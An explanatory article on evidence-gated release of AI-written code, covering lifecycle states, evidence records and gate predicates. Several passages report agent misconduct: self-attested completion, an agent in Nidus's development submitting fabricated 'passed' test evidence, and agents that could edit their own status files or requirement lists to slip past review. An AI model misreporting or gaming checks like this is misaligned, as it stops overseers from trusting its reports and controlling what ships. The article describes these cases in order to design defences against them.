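# Evidence-gated release of AI-written software changes, with approvals tied to an exact version

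## How an agent's change travels from a task to running software

Evidence-gated release controls how changes reach running software. A proposed change moves through states such as built, reviewed and approved, and it enters the next state only when stored records about that exact version satisfy a rule, called a gate, that the team set beforehand. Software teams used gates for human programmers' work long before language models could program, but coding agents have made the details matter more. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads source code, edits it, runs commands and tests, and submits the result, often with nobody watching.

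Alternating work with checkpoints is older still. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) cites Cooper's 1990 stage-gate model of product development as one motive for mandatory review checkpoints. In Madatha's system, a conventional program tracks which phase an agent's work has reached and blocks the next phase until stated conditions hold. Source code adds a difficulty because it can change a minute after review while its title on the screen stays the same.

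### From an issue to a pull request

Suppose an online shop's login page lets people enter any number of wrong passwords. Someone files an issue, which is a written task, to limit failed logins to five a minute for each account, and the shop assigns it to a coding agent.

The shop keeps its source code in a repository, which holds the files and their version history. Git, the most widely used version-control program, stores that history as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the repository with an author, a message and a pointer to the commit or commits before it. Git feeds all of this into a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. That string, the commit hash, becomes the commit's name. Changing one character in any file, or anywhere in the earlier history, produces a different hash, so two people who quote the same one can be confident they mean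 the same files with the same history.

The shop ships its software from the main line of development, whose latest commit is M1. The agent starts a branch, a separate line of commits, from M1. It finds the function that checks passwords, adds a counter of failed attempts for each account, and writes a test that enters six wrong passwords and checks that the sixth attempt is refused. It runs the tests, which pass, and records its changes as commit A.

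Then it opens a pull request. On GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, this is a proposal to merge a branch into the main line, with a page for the description, discussion and test results. Two commits determine what the pull request contains at any moment. The head is the newest commit of the proposed change, here A, and the base is the main-line commit that GitHub compares it against, here M1. Reviewers usually read the diff, which consists of the lines added and removed between base and head.

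The new pull request also triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed version on a server separate from the agent's. This version passes, but a human reviewer then finds a fault that the tests don't cover. Each server process keeps its own counter in memory, and the shop runs three processes, so an attacker who spreads the attempts evenly across them gets fifteen guesses a minute. After she comments on the fault, the agent adds commit B, which moves the counter into a database that all three processes share. Commit B also passes CI. The pull request keeps its number and title, but its head is now B, so the earlier test results don't apply to the code now proposed for merging.

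Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) show a real exchange of this kind in *AIDev*. GitHub's agent, Copilot, received an issue, wrote a patch and opened a pull request. A human reviewer commented, and Copilot answered with a follow-up commit and a reply. They add that not every coding agent can yet respond to review comments.

### From the merge to production

While the reviewer and the agent are busy, a colleague merges a change that adds a second way to log in, for the shop's mobile app. This moves the main line from M1 to M2. Overlapping changes are common where agents work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular public repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request.

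A merge combines the branch with the main line. Git compares both B and M2 with M1, the commit where they diverged, and keeps both sets of edits. If both sides changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to resolve it. Here the edits are in different files, so the merge succeeds and produces a new commit, the merged result, whose parents are B and M2. Nobody has yet read or tested those files together. The colleague wrote the mobile login before the limit existed, and her code doesn't use the counter.

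A build turns source files into a form a computer can run. The shop's build produces an image, a package that contains the program and the libraries it needs. The image has a digest, a short hash that identifies its exact bytes. Commit hashes and digests are two of the identifiers in use, and they differ in what counts as the same thing. Deployment means putting the image on servers and starting it. The first deployment goes to a staging environment, a running copy of the system for testing changes before they affect real users. This is unrelated to Git's "staging area", a list of edits waiting for the next commit. The next deployment goes to production, where customers log in.

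The order varies between teams. Some also build the head of an open pull request and try it in staging before they merge. That image and the one later built from the merged code are separate objects, normally with different digests.

### What agents alter

Human programmers also test their own code and announce too early that they have finished, but an agent can do all of this in one session without anyone else checking the work. Once someone assigns it an issue, Copilot's agent starts on a virtual machine in the cloud, finds and edits the relevant code, runs tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. The developer hears about it when the task is over. In the shop, the same agent wrote the counter, wrote and ran its test, and reported success. It wrongly assumed that the system had one server process instead of three, and the test could hardly have exposed this mistake because it relied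 on the same assumption as the code.

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "self-attested completion", in which the worker that performed an action also declares it successful, based on some intermediate signal. They encountered it while running coding agents on MewDesign, a commercial design product. They also list a second recurring failure, in which the head or the base changes after an agent has reasoned about it. The paper is a company's account of its own practice, but both failures are easy to reproduce on paper, as the login limit example shows.

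The other difference is volume. The largest public collection of agents' pull requests is AIDev, maintained by Li and colleagues. They count 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Their earlier paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), reported 456,535. The full count had not changed by October 2026, when *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) gave the same figure. A smaller, curated part of the collection has grown. When Yu, Liu and Zhang downloaded it on 30 August 2026 for *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), it held 71,677 pull requests from six agents, the latest from October 2025. About two thirds of those had been merged, but the rate ranged from 51% for Copilot to 83% for Codex, and Codex supplied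 half the pull requests, so the average is a poor guide to any one agent's rate.

AIDev's total is about a fiftieth of the 43.2 million pull requests that GitHub merges in an average month (*Octoverse*, 2025). Its data is also old for such a fast-moving field, and it can include only work that carries an agent's mark. Later figures suggest that AI's share is growing. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the share of commits attributable to AI, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026 in the projects it followed. Amplifying (2026), a private tracker, found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, though this was a small sample from one moment.

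These changes are also merged quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests in 391 Java repositories and found a median time to merge of 0.6 hours for agent-supported ones and 9.7 hours for human ones, although the agent-supported ones changed more code (a median of 93 lines against 52). Most of those repositories are small and young, with a median of three contributors, so the results may not carry over to a large company. But review is also thin in more popular projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's original curated set, all from repositories with more than 100 stars, and found that 24.2% had received a formal review and 39.7% had received a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

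### More code, fewer extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper from May that has not been peer reviewed, examines how much of the additional code reaches users. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot and when. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active over the preceding twelve weeks and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared each developer's weekly output with that person's own earlier average. Their preferred estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting has died down.

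| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents supervised live | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times the old level |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

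The main finding of Demirer and colleagues is that commits rose by 180% while releases rose by 30%. The commit figure includes agents working alone, but the release figure excludes them because they cannot publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

People may take up new tools just when they are about to be busy, which would inflate every row of the table. To estimate this effect, the authors applied the same method to developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, compared with 109% for supervised agents. The release figures are the weakest part of the study. They rest on the minority of developers who had published releases in the weeks before adoption, and the effect is clear for Claude Code (29%) but close to zero, with wide margins of error, for Copilot's supervised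 agent and for Codex. A GitHub release is a packaged version with a number and a list of changes, so a web shop that deploys every day may never publish one. The study also covers only public repositories.

To explain the pattern, the authors model each stage of production as a combination of what the previous stage delivers and fresh effort at the stage itself. If the previous stage delivers $A$ times as much while the effort stays fixed, output grows by the factor

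$$[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much the stage depends on the work it receives, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra incoming work can replace effort. The autocomplete figures fit best with $\theta$ near 0.75 and $\sigma$ near 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. As $A$ grows without limit, the factor approaches $0.25^{-1/3}$, or about 1.59. The next stage therefore delivers at most 59% more, however much code arrives, until somebody puts more effort into it.

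The authors call the model highly stylised, and it cannot identify whether the bottleneck is reading the code, for which human capacity is limited, testing it, or deciding what to ship. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood he thinks that teams still use workflows designed before AI and should move people towards the end of the process. If he is right, a gate that requires more human time worsens the bottleneck, so its benefits must justify the added time.

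### Tested and approved, but which version?

Suppose the agent ends its session by reporting that the login limit is implemented, tested and approved. Readers need to know what evidence supports "tested" and "approved", and which version of the code each word describes. By the time the merged result exists, the shop has at least four versions that someone might mean.

| Version | Web login | Mobile login | Tests so far |
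|---|---|---|---|
| A | five failures a minute per server process | absent | the agent's and CI, all passed |
| B | five failures a minute in total | absent | the agent's and CI, all passed |
| M2 | no limit | no limit | the colleague's and CI, all passed |
| Merged result | five failures a minute in total | no limit | none |

"Tested" describes the first three rows but not the last, which the shop is about to build and deploy. Even in the first three rows, it covers only the behaviour that the tests exercised. A passed all of them and still allowed fifteen guesses.

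Pang and colleagues similarly note that a local test, a green CI result, a successful build and the digest of a running image support different claims, and that none can replace another. A successful build shows that the source can be turned into a program. A digest read from a production server identifies the image running there but doesn't show whether that image is faulty.

"Approved" is harder to define, because people tend to approve a pull request by its number or title. The shop's pull request kept the same number while its contents changed from A in the morning to B in the afternoon. Once the main line had moved to M2, merging B no longer produced the code that the reviewer had seen.

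## The six states, and what makes each one observable

"Implemented, tested and approved" would be more useful if each word stood for a condition that a colleague could check without asking the agent. A lifecycle state is a condition of that kind. It applies to one exact version of a change, and whether it holds depends only on stored records outside the agent's own account. In logical terms it is a predicate, a statement with blanks that becomes true or false once someone fills them in. Version $v$ is in state $s$ at time $t$ when

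$$P_s(v, R_t) = \text{true},$$

where $R_t$ is the set of records that exist at that time and $P_s$ is the rule that the team wrote down for the state. Two people who apply the rule to the same records must get the same answer. If a test ran and nobody kept the result, the version isn't in any state that requires that test.

The $v$ can't always be a commit, because there is no code yet when the owner of a task settles what she wants, and the servers finally receive an image. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, therefore identifies the subject of a state by three items, $\sigma = (\text{kind}, \text{ref}, \text{digest})$. The kind might be a document revision, a Git commit or an image. The ref is the name people use to find the subject, such as the agent's branch, and the digest fixes its exact content. When the agent adds commit B, the ref stays the same but the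 digest changes, so the shop has a new subject and knows almost nothing about it.

Much of what teams call "status" doesn't meet this definition. A GitHub label such as "approved" is attached to the pull request, not to a specific commit. A ticket in the "In review" column shows whose turn it is, and an agent's closing message is at best a claim about records kept elsewhere. All three are fine for display. A program can set the label whenever the predicate holds, as long as the gate evaluates the predicate and ignores the label.

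### Six states and their records

| State | Record that shows it | Who may write the record | What the state does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped | A numbered version of the plan, with the behaviour wanted and the code the agent may touch, and the owner's acceptance of that version | Anyone may draft the plan; only the task's owner may accept it | That the plan covers everything, or that any code exists |
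| Built | A build result that pairs a source commit with an image digest | The CI server | That the program is correct, or that its tests passed |
| Staged | A reading from the staging environment that shows this digest running and answering requests | A monitor in that environment | That anyone tried the new behaviour, or that production will behave the same way |
| Reviewed | A finished review that names the head and the base and lists the findings | The reviewer | That there were no findings, or that the reviewer agrees to a release |
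| Approved | A decision that names one action, one version and the person who decided | Someone on the team's list of approvers | That the action happened, or that it worked |
| Released | A reading from production that shows this digest serving customers on every server process | A monitor in production | That the software behaves acceptably, or that it will still be running tomorrow |

The plan is a document, reviewers read commits, and servers run images. "B is staged" therefore means that the image a build record pairs with B is running in staging. Without the build record, nobody can trace a digest on a server back to the source code.

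Commit A shows why the last column matters. The shop had scoped, built and reviewed it, but the review found the faulty counter, so the commit was correctly marked "reviewed" even though it should not be shipped. The only evidence supporting the merged result is an accepted plan.

People probably misread "released" more than any other state, because the person who deploys something gets an immediate response. At MewDesign, an endpoint once accepted a deployment request before the running software had changed, and Pang and colleagues have since required a health check and a reading of the image in service. Koch separates four facts: the rules permit an action, the action was carried out, someone observed the outcome, and the outcome is acceptable. A deployment that times out can leave the outcome unknown. In the shop, the new image might start on two of the three server processes while the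 third keeps running the old one, which would still let an attacker guess without limit. The predicate therefore has to require the new digest on all three.

The column about writers is harder to enforce than it looks. MewDesign's automated workers post to GitHub through a human's account, and Pang and colleagues say that the authorship data can't cleanly separate the human's comments from the machine's. Even a record that anyone can read is weak if nobody can tell who wrote it. The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account and bar that account from reviewing or approving its own work.

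### Reading the whole situation at once

A gate usually needs several of these records together. Pang and colleagues write the engineering state at time $t$ as a tuple, an ordered list of eight components:

$$G_t = \langle I, P, B, H, R, Q, D, E \rangle_t$$

The tuple uses the paper's letters, so its $B$ is unrelated to the shop's commit B. The shop's values below describe the moment just after the colleague's mobile login reached the main line, before anyone had reviewed or merged the agent's second commit.

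| Component | What it holds | The shop's value |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the issue | open, assigned to the agent |
| $P$ | the plan and its version | version 1: five failed logins a minute for each account |
| $B$ | how the branches relate | the agent's branch left the main line at M1; the main line is now at M2 |
| $H$ | the exact head | commit B |
| $R$ | reviews | one for A, with a finding; none for B |
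| $Q$ | CI results | A and B passed |
| $D$ | deployments | production runs the image built from M1 |
| $E$ | evidence records | the stored CI results for A and B, and the finding on A |

Each of MewDesign's automated workers starts when a predicate over this tuple becomes true. For example, the worker that releases to the test environment may start when the review ledger for the current head has no open findings and no other test release of the same item is under way. The language model can interpret the context and choose what to do, but its explanation of why it should act now does not affect whether the predicate is true.

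The rule for closing a work item has the same form:

$$\text{close}(G) \Rightarrow \forall q \in \mathcal{E}_{req}\ \exists e \in E(G):\ e.\text{claim} = q \,\wedge\, e.\text{version} = H(G) \,\wedge\, e.\text{result} = \text{pass}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{req}$ is the list of claims that the transition requires. The item may close only if each claim has at least one passing record about the current head. This works well until the merge. Afterwards, the head is still commit B, but the image that the shop is about to ship comes from the merged result, which has a different hash. A literal reading would therefore exclude every record about that image. In practice, MewDesign's release worker follows the merge's build and also stores the merge commit. A team that copies the formula should write down which version $H$ stands for after the merge.

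The tuple is also not a true snapshot, because a program reads its components one after another from GitHub, the CI system and the servers. The head can move between the second reading and the fifth. MewDesign's workers try to avoid conflicts by taking a lease, a temporary claim on a work item, but the lease is another stored record. Two workers can both check, find no lease and write, and Pang and colleagues concede that this race remains.

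### One writer, and a version number on every request

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) closes that gap for its own lifecycle record by allowing only one component, the State Gateway, to write to it. A controller assigns tasks, a worker edits code and a reviewer judges the result, but these roles can change the official state only by sending requests to the gateway.

Each request to change the state carries the name of the operation, the caller's role, a key that identifies repeats, the evidence, and the number of the state version that the caller believes to be current. This number counts changes to the lifecycle record and is separate from any commit hash. Database programmers call the technique compare-and-set: the write goes through only if the value is still the one that the writer read. Zhao and colleagues state the condition as

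$$\text{Accept}(m, S_v) \Rightarrow \text{Current}(v) \wedge \text{Authorized}(m) \wedge \text{Bound}(r, d, a, q, h).$$

If the gateway accepts request $m$ in state $S_v$, then $v$ was the current version, the caller was authorized to make the request, and all the identifiers the operation needed agreed. An operation may need identifiers for the task's route $r$, its dispatch $d$, the artifact $a$, the report $q$ and an outside observation $h$.

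Suppose the shop used such a gateway. The official state is at version 41, which shows that the login task was sent to the worker and has no result yet. The worker finishes commit B. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, captures the complete diff, computes its digest and stores a report that nobody can alter. The controller then sends the gateway a request to accept the result, with 41 as the expected version. The gateway confirms that 41 is current, that the controller is allowed to make this request, and that the task, diff and report match. It tries the update on a copy of the state and, when that succeeds, writes version 42 and a log entry in one step.

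Suppose a network fault had caused a second controller process to start. It also read the state at version 41, and it holds an older report about commit A. Its request arrives a moment later with version 41, but the state is now at version 42, so the gateway rejects the request and leaves the state unchanged. The second process can read the state again and resend its request with version 42, but this fails too, because the task now has an accepted result and the old report describes a different diff. Both checks are needed because the version check catches a caller with out-of-date state, while the identifier comparison catches old evidence from a caller that has the current version. A retry sent because the first response was lost carries the same key as the original request, so it gets the original result back.

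A system can merge the losing update in such a race into the newest version, or set it aside. *AstronOS* (2026), a runtime for long-running agent work, does both. When two writers collide over a case summary, its storage layer merges the second edit into the newest version and tries again. When an analysis comes back for a version that has since changed, the system records that the version changed and leaves the result uninterpreted. Automatic merging is reasonable for a summary but would be a bad policy for approvals, because the approver decided on the state before the collision.

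The gateway does not determine whether the login limit works, and its designers don't claim that it would withstand a compromised host. Its last state, a finalised task, does not authorise merging or releasing anything. The gateway is also strict enough that, in the designers' own trial, many runs got stuck on requests that the agents had filled in wrongly.

### Can a state run backwards?

Suppose that the shop approves commit B and the reviewer then notices something else wrong with it. It is tempting to say that B has gone back to "built". Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, rules this out. The paper deals with the prompts, tools and models that make up an agent system, and not with code patches, but the problem is the same. Each fixed revision moves along one line:

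$$\text{Draft} < \text{Validated} < \text{Approved} < \text{Released} < \text{Deprecated} < \text{Archived}$$

A revision can only move forward through the states. Any edit to the content creates a new revision, which starts at the first state, while the old revision keeps the state it had reached.

To capture problems that the lifecycle state doesn't show, Quessadda-Vial also records four other properties of a revision: quality, assurance (how complete the evidence is), impact (whether a change elsewhere affects this revision) and eligibility (whether anyone may use it now). A function computes eligibility from the lifecycle state and the other three properties. If someone edits a prompt, the agent that uses the prompt and the workflow that uses the agent are both marked as affected. The workflow remains Released, because that state records a past release, but it can lose its eligibility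 until someone reassesses it.

Other designs similarly separate an item's state from whether it is out of date. *XFlow* (2026), a system for programming multi-agent workflows, moves each value from Unknown through Proposed and Validated to Committed, and records separately whether the value still matches the inputs it came from. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), which covers publishing agents within an organisation, an agent whose last evaluation is too old is flagged "stale" and re-evaluated, and its state changes only if it fails the new evaluation.

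Defining states as predicates doesn't guarantee that a version only moves forward through them. A state is permanent once reached if its predicate tests only whether a certain record exists and nobody ever deletes records. For example, "someone finished a review of B" stays true once the review is recorded. "B has no open findings" lacks this guarantee because the next comment can make it false. The six states in the table are safest when defined as things that have happened to a version. Open findings, lapsed approvals and the image now in service are facts about the present, and a team should store them in separate fields. A gate can then require both kinds of fact.

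Madatha's control plane does let work move backwards, which makes sense because its phases track progress on a ticket. A file called phase-state.json records which phase the work has reached: specification, design, implementation, test, review, security or finalising, with two numbers left free for later additions. A phase can't start until the one before it has an end time. It can't end until all required receipts are present and, if agents wrote files during the phase, a security scan of the added lines has come back clean. When a human rejects the work at review, the program logs who rejected it and when, sends the work back one phase to testing, and resets the allowance of three automatic repair attempts.

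A phase therefore describes what the team is doing, while a state describes what the records establish about a version. When the reviewer rejects the first attempt at the login limit, the ticket goes back to testing, commit A remains reviewed, and commit B starts with only the plan. A team can use both, but phases can't replace states. None of the guards Madatha lists compares commit hashes, so if the agent added a commit after the review phase closed, the file would still show a completed review.

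| Model | What carries the state | Usual path | After a rejection or a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quessadda-Vial | one revision of a configuration item | Draft to Archived, in six steps | a new revision starts; the old one keeps its state |
| Madatha | the work on one ticket | specification to finalising, in seven phases | the previous phase reopens |
| Zhao and colleagues | the official record of one goal | task prepared, sent, result accepted, review accepted, finalised | the gateway refuses, and the record stays as it was |
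| Pang and colleagues | a work item at its current head | no single path; each worker has its own trigger | the worker stops, and a new head needs new evidence |
| *XFlow* | one value in a workflow | Unknown, Proposed, Validated, Committed | a failed candidate becomes Invalid |

These are designs, and the choice of steps rests more on judgement than measurement. Madatha admits that five or twelve phases might enforce much the same rules, and has not measured how much time the phases add.

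### Hard cases

An agent can edit its own status file. If commit B contains a file with the line "review: complete", that line is part of the version under examination and doesn't show that B was reviewed. Zhao and colleagues explicitly say that editing such a file does not count as a transition. *Nidus* (2026), which describes an engineering system that checks AI-written work against stored obligations, reports a subtler case. During the system's development, an agent submitted evidence in the proper format, with a named witness and the status "passed", for features it had never tested. A predicate that checked only whether the record was in the right place would have been true. The developers then made it impossible to submit evidence without running the tests. This is why the table of six states needs its third column. The same concern applies to Madatha's phase file, which is in the project's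 documentation folder, where a coding agent can often write. A team that adopts the design should make sure that only the phase program can change the file.

Teams can do staging and review in either order. One team might stage each commit first so that reviewers don't waste time on a version that crashes, while another might review first because its staging environment is slow and always busy. A version that goes through both ends up staged and reviewed either way, because neither predicate depends on the other. The order does affect how much work the team repeats. If the shop had staged commit A in the morning, the reviewer's finding would have led to commit B, which would have needed its own staging run.

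Splitting a task is harder, because people then disagree about what is finished. When the shop discovers that the mobile login ignores the limit, it may decide to handle the two logins as separate changes. The plan gets a second version, the web change keeps commit B, and a new branch starts for the mobile app. The build and review records of B remain true because its content is the same, but its scope has changed, so the owner has to accept the new plan before B counts as scoped under it. From then on, each change has its own states. The issue has none of the six, but the shop can compute a status for it, which becomes resolved when both changes are released. If the web change ships first, moving the ticket to "Done" at that point would be wrong, because an attacker could still guess passwords through the app.

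Finally, suppose the limit goes live and someone uses it to lock customers out by typing wrong passwords into their accounts. The shop can revert the merge, which creates a new commit that undoes the edits, or roll back, which puts the previous image on the servers again. In both cases the version with the limit remains released, because production ran it, but the record of what is in service now shows a different version. The revert commit is a new version that needs its own records, even if its files match those of M2 exactly.

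A rollback creates no new version, which makes it look safer than it is. The old image has a complete set of records, but they date from an earlier environment. *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared, versioned record of a project's commitments. Its rule for rollback is to restore the earlier state, keep all the evidence gathered since, and reassess which of it applies. In the shop, commit B added a table to the database. The old image ignores the table and will probably run as before. If B had renamed a column instead, the old image might fail at the first login, despite its clean staging record.

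### Required evidence without a fixed sequence

Few teams move through the six states in a fixed order. The six-state model can still largely fit their work if they record which predicates each transition requires separately from which predicates must come before others.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* separates the gates from the order of the states in its notation. A transition from state $s$ to $s'$ on evidence $e$ exists only if $\text{gate}(s', e)$ is true. The gate depends on the evidence and the state the agent is about to enter, but not on the state it is leaving. A separate list of permitted transitions sets the order, so a team could change the list without changing any gate.

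For the login limit, the shop could require that a version be scoped, built, staged, reviewed and approved before release. Order matters only where one record depends on another. Staging needs an image, so the build must come first. The approver relies on the other records, so approval comes after them. If scoping also comes first, three orders remain, because the review can come before the build, between the build and staging, or after both. A fixed pipeline would needlessly forbid two of them. *Nidus* stores such dependencies as a graph without loops, and when a gate's predecessor is missing, the system rejects the delivery and names that predecessor.

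Scoping comes first because acceptance criteria written after the code tend to fit the code, though nothing in Git prevents someone from writing them last. An agent that had just tested its counter on one process might propose "no more than five failures a minute in each server process" as the requirement, and commit A would satisfy it. Koch freezes the requirements, the acceptance criteria and the policy before verification begins, and later proposals apply only to the next round.

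The list of required predicates can also differ between changes. A corrected spelling on the help page hardly needs a staging run, and a two-person company may have no staging environment. Such a team should leave "staged" off its list. If it marks every version as staged to satisfy a tool, nobody can rely on that mark for the changes that do need a staging run. Some published designs allow the list to vary. Madatha requires a separate review of the specification only for tickets in the two more critical tiers, and Quessadda-Vial lets each organisation decide which combination of properties makes a revision eligible.

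If the list of requirements is an ordinary file in the repository, an agent that can't get its change reviewed can delete "reviewed" from the list in the same commit. The gate must therefore take its list from somewhere the agent can't write. Koch's design does this for the whole context of the decision, including the policy, the risk level and the version under examination.

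## When a record counts as evidence for a transition

A protected list sets the requirements for a gate, which must still check whether the stored records meet them. Many records look convincing but prove little. A test log may lack a commit hash, describe an earlier commit, or come from a suite that doesn't test the login page. Koch sorts such failures on a six-step ladder, and a record that reaches one step can still fail at the next.

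| Step | What has to hold | Something that stops just short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The record exists where the gate can read it | The agent's statement that it ran the tests, with no log |
| Structurally complete | The record has every field, in the agreed format | A test log without a commit hash |
| Sufficient | The records together establish every required property | A complete report from a test of the login page's layout |
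| Admissible | The records concern this version and this policy, and are still current | A pass for commit A when the head is commit B |
| Eligible for this gate | Every required claim has admissible support, and the approvals and exceptions are valid | A full set of test results with no approval |
| Effect authorized | A last check, immediately before the action, finds that nothing has changed | An approved release whose image someone has just replaced |

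The fabricated record from the development of *Nidus*, for example, reached the second step although no test supported it. Koch proposes comparing the whole ladder with weaker rules, such as accepting any record that exists, fits the format or carries a signature. This comparison has not yet been done, so only argument supports the ladder so far.

### The fields of a record

Pang and colleagues give each evidence record six fields. Here they are for one record about the shop's login limit.

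| Field | Value | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An account gets no sixth guess within a minute | What the result is about |
| Artifact | The source code on the agent's branch | Whether the check ran on source code or on a built image |
| Version | Commit B | Whether the result belongs to A or to B |
| Verifier | The login tests on the CI server | What stands behind the result |
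| Result | Pass | Whether the check finished, and how |
| Timestamp | 14:20 that day | Whether the check came before or after some other event |

Each of Koch's records also includes the properties it is meant to establish, the policy in force, a digest or signature that exposes tampering, how independent the checker is from the author, and which changes would make the record out of date.

The verifier field matters most when an agent does the work. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) separates hard from soft evidence by what a checker has to trust. It counts evidence as hard if a procedure can check it against something outside the agent, without access to the agent's internal state. A fresh run of the test suite is hard evidence. The agent's reasoning and its summary of a test run are soft, even when both are honest. Because the distinction concerns only trust, a fresh run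 of a useless test is still hard evidence.

The result field needs more than two values. Koch allows pass, fail, error and unknown, because a test server crash doesn't show whether the code works. On GitHub, a team can require a check before a merge, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) warns that a check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" also satisfies the requirement. If the shop's evidence check finds no record for commit B, it has to report a failure, because GitHub would allow the merge if the check were skipped.

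Pang and colleagues' closure rule says a work item may close once every required claim has at least one passing record about the current head. They add that, where practical, the verifier should use a different source from the one that produced the conclusion. For example, a program can read the running image's digest after a deployment request. The source can be another system and doesn't have to be another person.

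The formula alone is too permissive. It doesn't compare a record's claim with what the verifier can check, and one passing record satisfies it even if another record for the same claim and commit shows a failure.

### Covering every required property

Koch's sufficiency rule deals with both problems. Each source of evidence has a profile, which lists the properties it can establish, and the gate gets the profile from somewhere other than the source itself. A unit test, for example, can't establish that a human with authority agreed to anything, and an inventory of software components can't establish that the program meets its requirements. For a passing record $e$, the gate trusts only

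$$\text{TrustedProps}(e) = \text{properties}(e) \cap \text{Cap}(\text{source}(e)).$$

These are the properties that the record claims and that also appear in its source's profile, $\text{Cap}$. Each claim $c$ has a set of required properties, $\text{Req}(c)$. The evidence is sufficient when

$$\text{Req}(c) \subseteq \bigcup_{e \in \text{Pass}(c)} \text{TrustedProps}(e),$$

where $\text{Pass}(c)$ is the set of passing records that support $c$, provided that no record about $c$ reports a failure or an error.

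Suppose the shop builds commit B and runs it in staging on three server processes, as in production. The claim is that an account allows at most five wrong passwords a minute, and the shop requires three properties. The server must refuse a sixth attempt within the minute (*refuses*). The limit must still apply when the attempts go to different processes (*shared*). The customer must be able to log in again after the minute ends (*reopens*).

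The CI tests start a single server process and can move its clock forward, so their profile contains *refuses* and *reopens*. The shop also has a staging probe, a small program that sends wrong passwords to the three processes in turn. Its profile contains *refuses* and *shared*. When the agent filled in the labels on the CI record, it claimed all three properties.

| Record about commit B | Properties claimed | Source's profile | Properties trusted |
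|---|---|---|---|
| CI tests, pass | refuses, shared, reopens | refuses, reopens | refuses, reopens |
| Staging probe, pass | refuses, shared | refuses, shared | refuses, shared |

The CI record alone doesn't cover *shared*, so the gate holds B back. Commit A lacked the same property when it passed all its tests. Once the probe passes, the two records together cover all three properties.

Koch's strict version rejects the whole CI record because the record lists a label outside its source's profile. The probe's record doesn't cover *reopens*, so commit B has to wait until someone submits the CI result with correct labels. The shop is delayed by a clerical error, but the rejection also alerts someone to the false label, which quietly trimming the list would not do.

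The ban on contradictory results matters for commit A, whose three processes each keep a separate count. Suppose the shop had staged A as well, and the probe first ran while two of the processes were restarting. Every attempt reached the same process, so the probe passed. An hour later it ran against all three and failed. The passing records for A now cover all three properties, and the closure rule, read literally, would accept them, but Koch's rule blocks A because of the failure.

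The ban also stops people from rerunning a check until it passes. A faulty version that passes one run in five by luck has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. But some failures aren't caused by the version being tested. If the network drops during a test of commit B, the formula leaves B blocked permanently, because the failed record is never removed. A team that adopts the rule needs a procedure for setting such a record aside that keeps the record, stores the cause and the name of the person who accepted the explanation, and only then counts a new run.

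Koch also covers cases where a team can't get evidence in time. If an attack is under way and the staging environment is down, someone with authority may waive the staging probe for this one release. The gate then stores "waived" instead of "pass", so nobody later mistakes the exception for a result. Postponing the probe until next week, unlike waiving it, doesn't open the gate. Nobody can waive certain requirements, including the match between the evidence and the exact version.

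A profile limits what kind of thing a record can establish but doesn't assess the record's quality. "The CI tests can establish *refuses*" remains true of the suite in general even if someone deletes the only test that tries a sixth password. Signatures don't help, because they protect a record from alteration but don't make its content true. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends asking which property a record supports, by what mechanism, under which trust assumptions and against which threat. In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) use "proof" to mean evidence that a gate may accept under a stated trust model, and they explicitly exclude a proof that the program is correct.

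### Evidence for each of the six transitions

How much evidence to require depends on the harm a mistake could do. The table compares the evidence for a spelling correction on the shop's help page with the evidence for the login limit. This is one reasonable selection, based on the kinds of evidence Koch lists for software (tests, static analysis, security scans, review, build records and runtime checks) and on MewDesign's rules for test releases.

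| State to enter | Spelling correction | Login limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped | The issue, which the owner has accepted as version 1 of the plan | A numbered plan with acceptance criteria that a test can decide, the code the agent may change, and the owner's acceptance |
| Built | A build log that pairs the commit with an image digest | The same log, with the versions of the compiler and libraries |
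| Staged | Not on the list | Passing tests and clean security scans for the commit; a reading of the digest in staging; the probe's result on all three processes |
| Reviewed | A finished review of the diff | A finished review that names head and base and lists its findings |
| Approved | Passing CI tests, and a decision that names the commit and the release | All the evidence above for this version, no open findings, a rollback plan, and a decision that names the exact version and the action |
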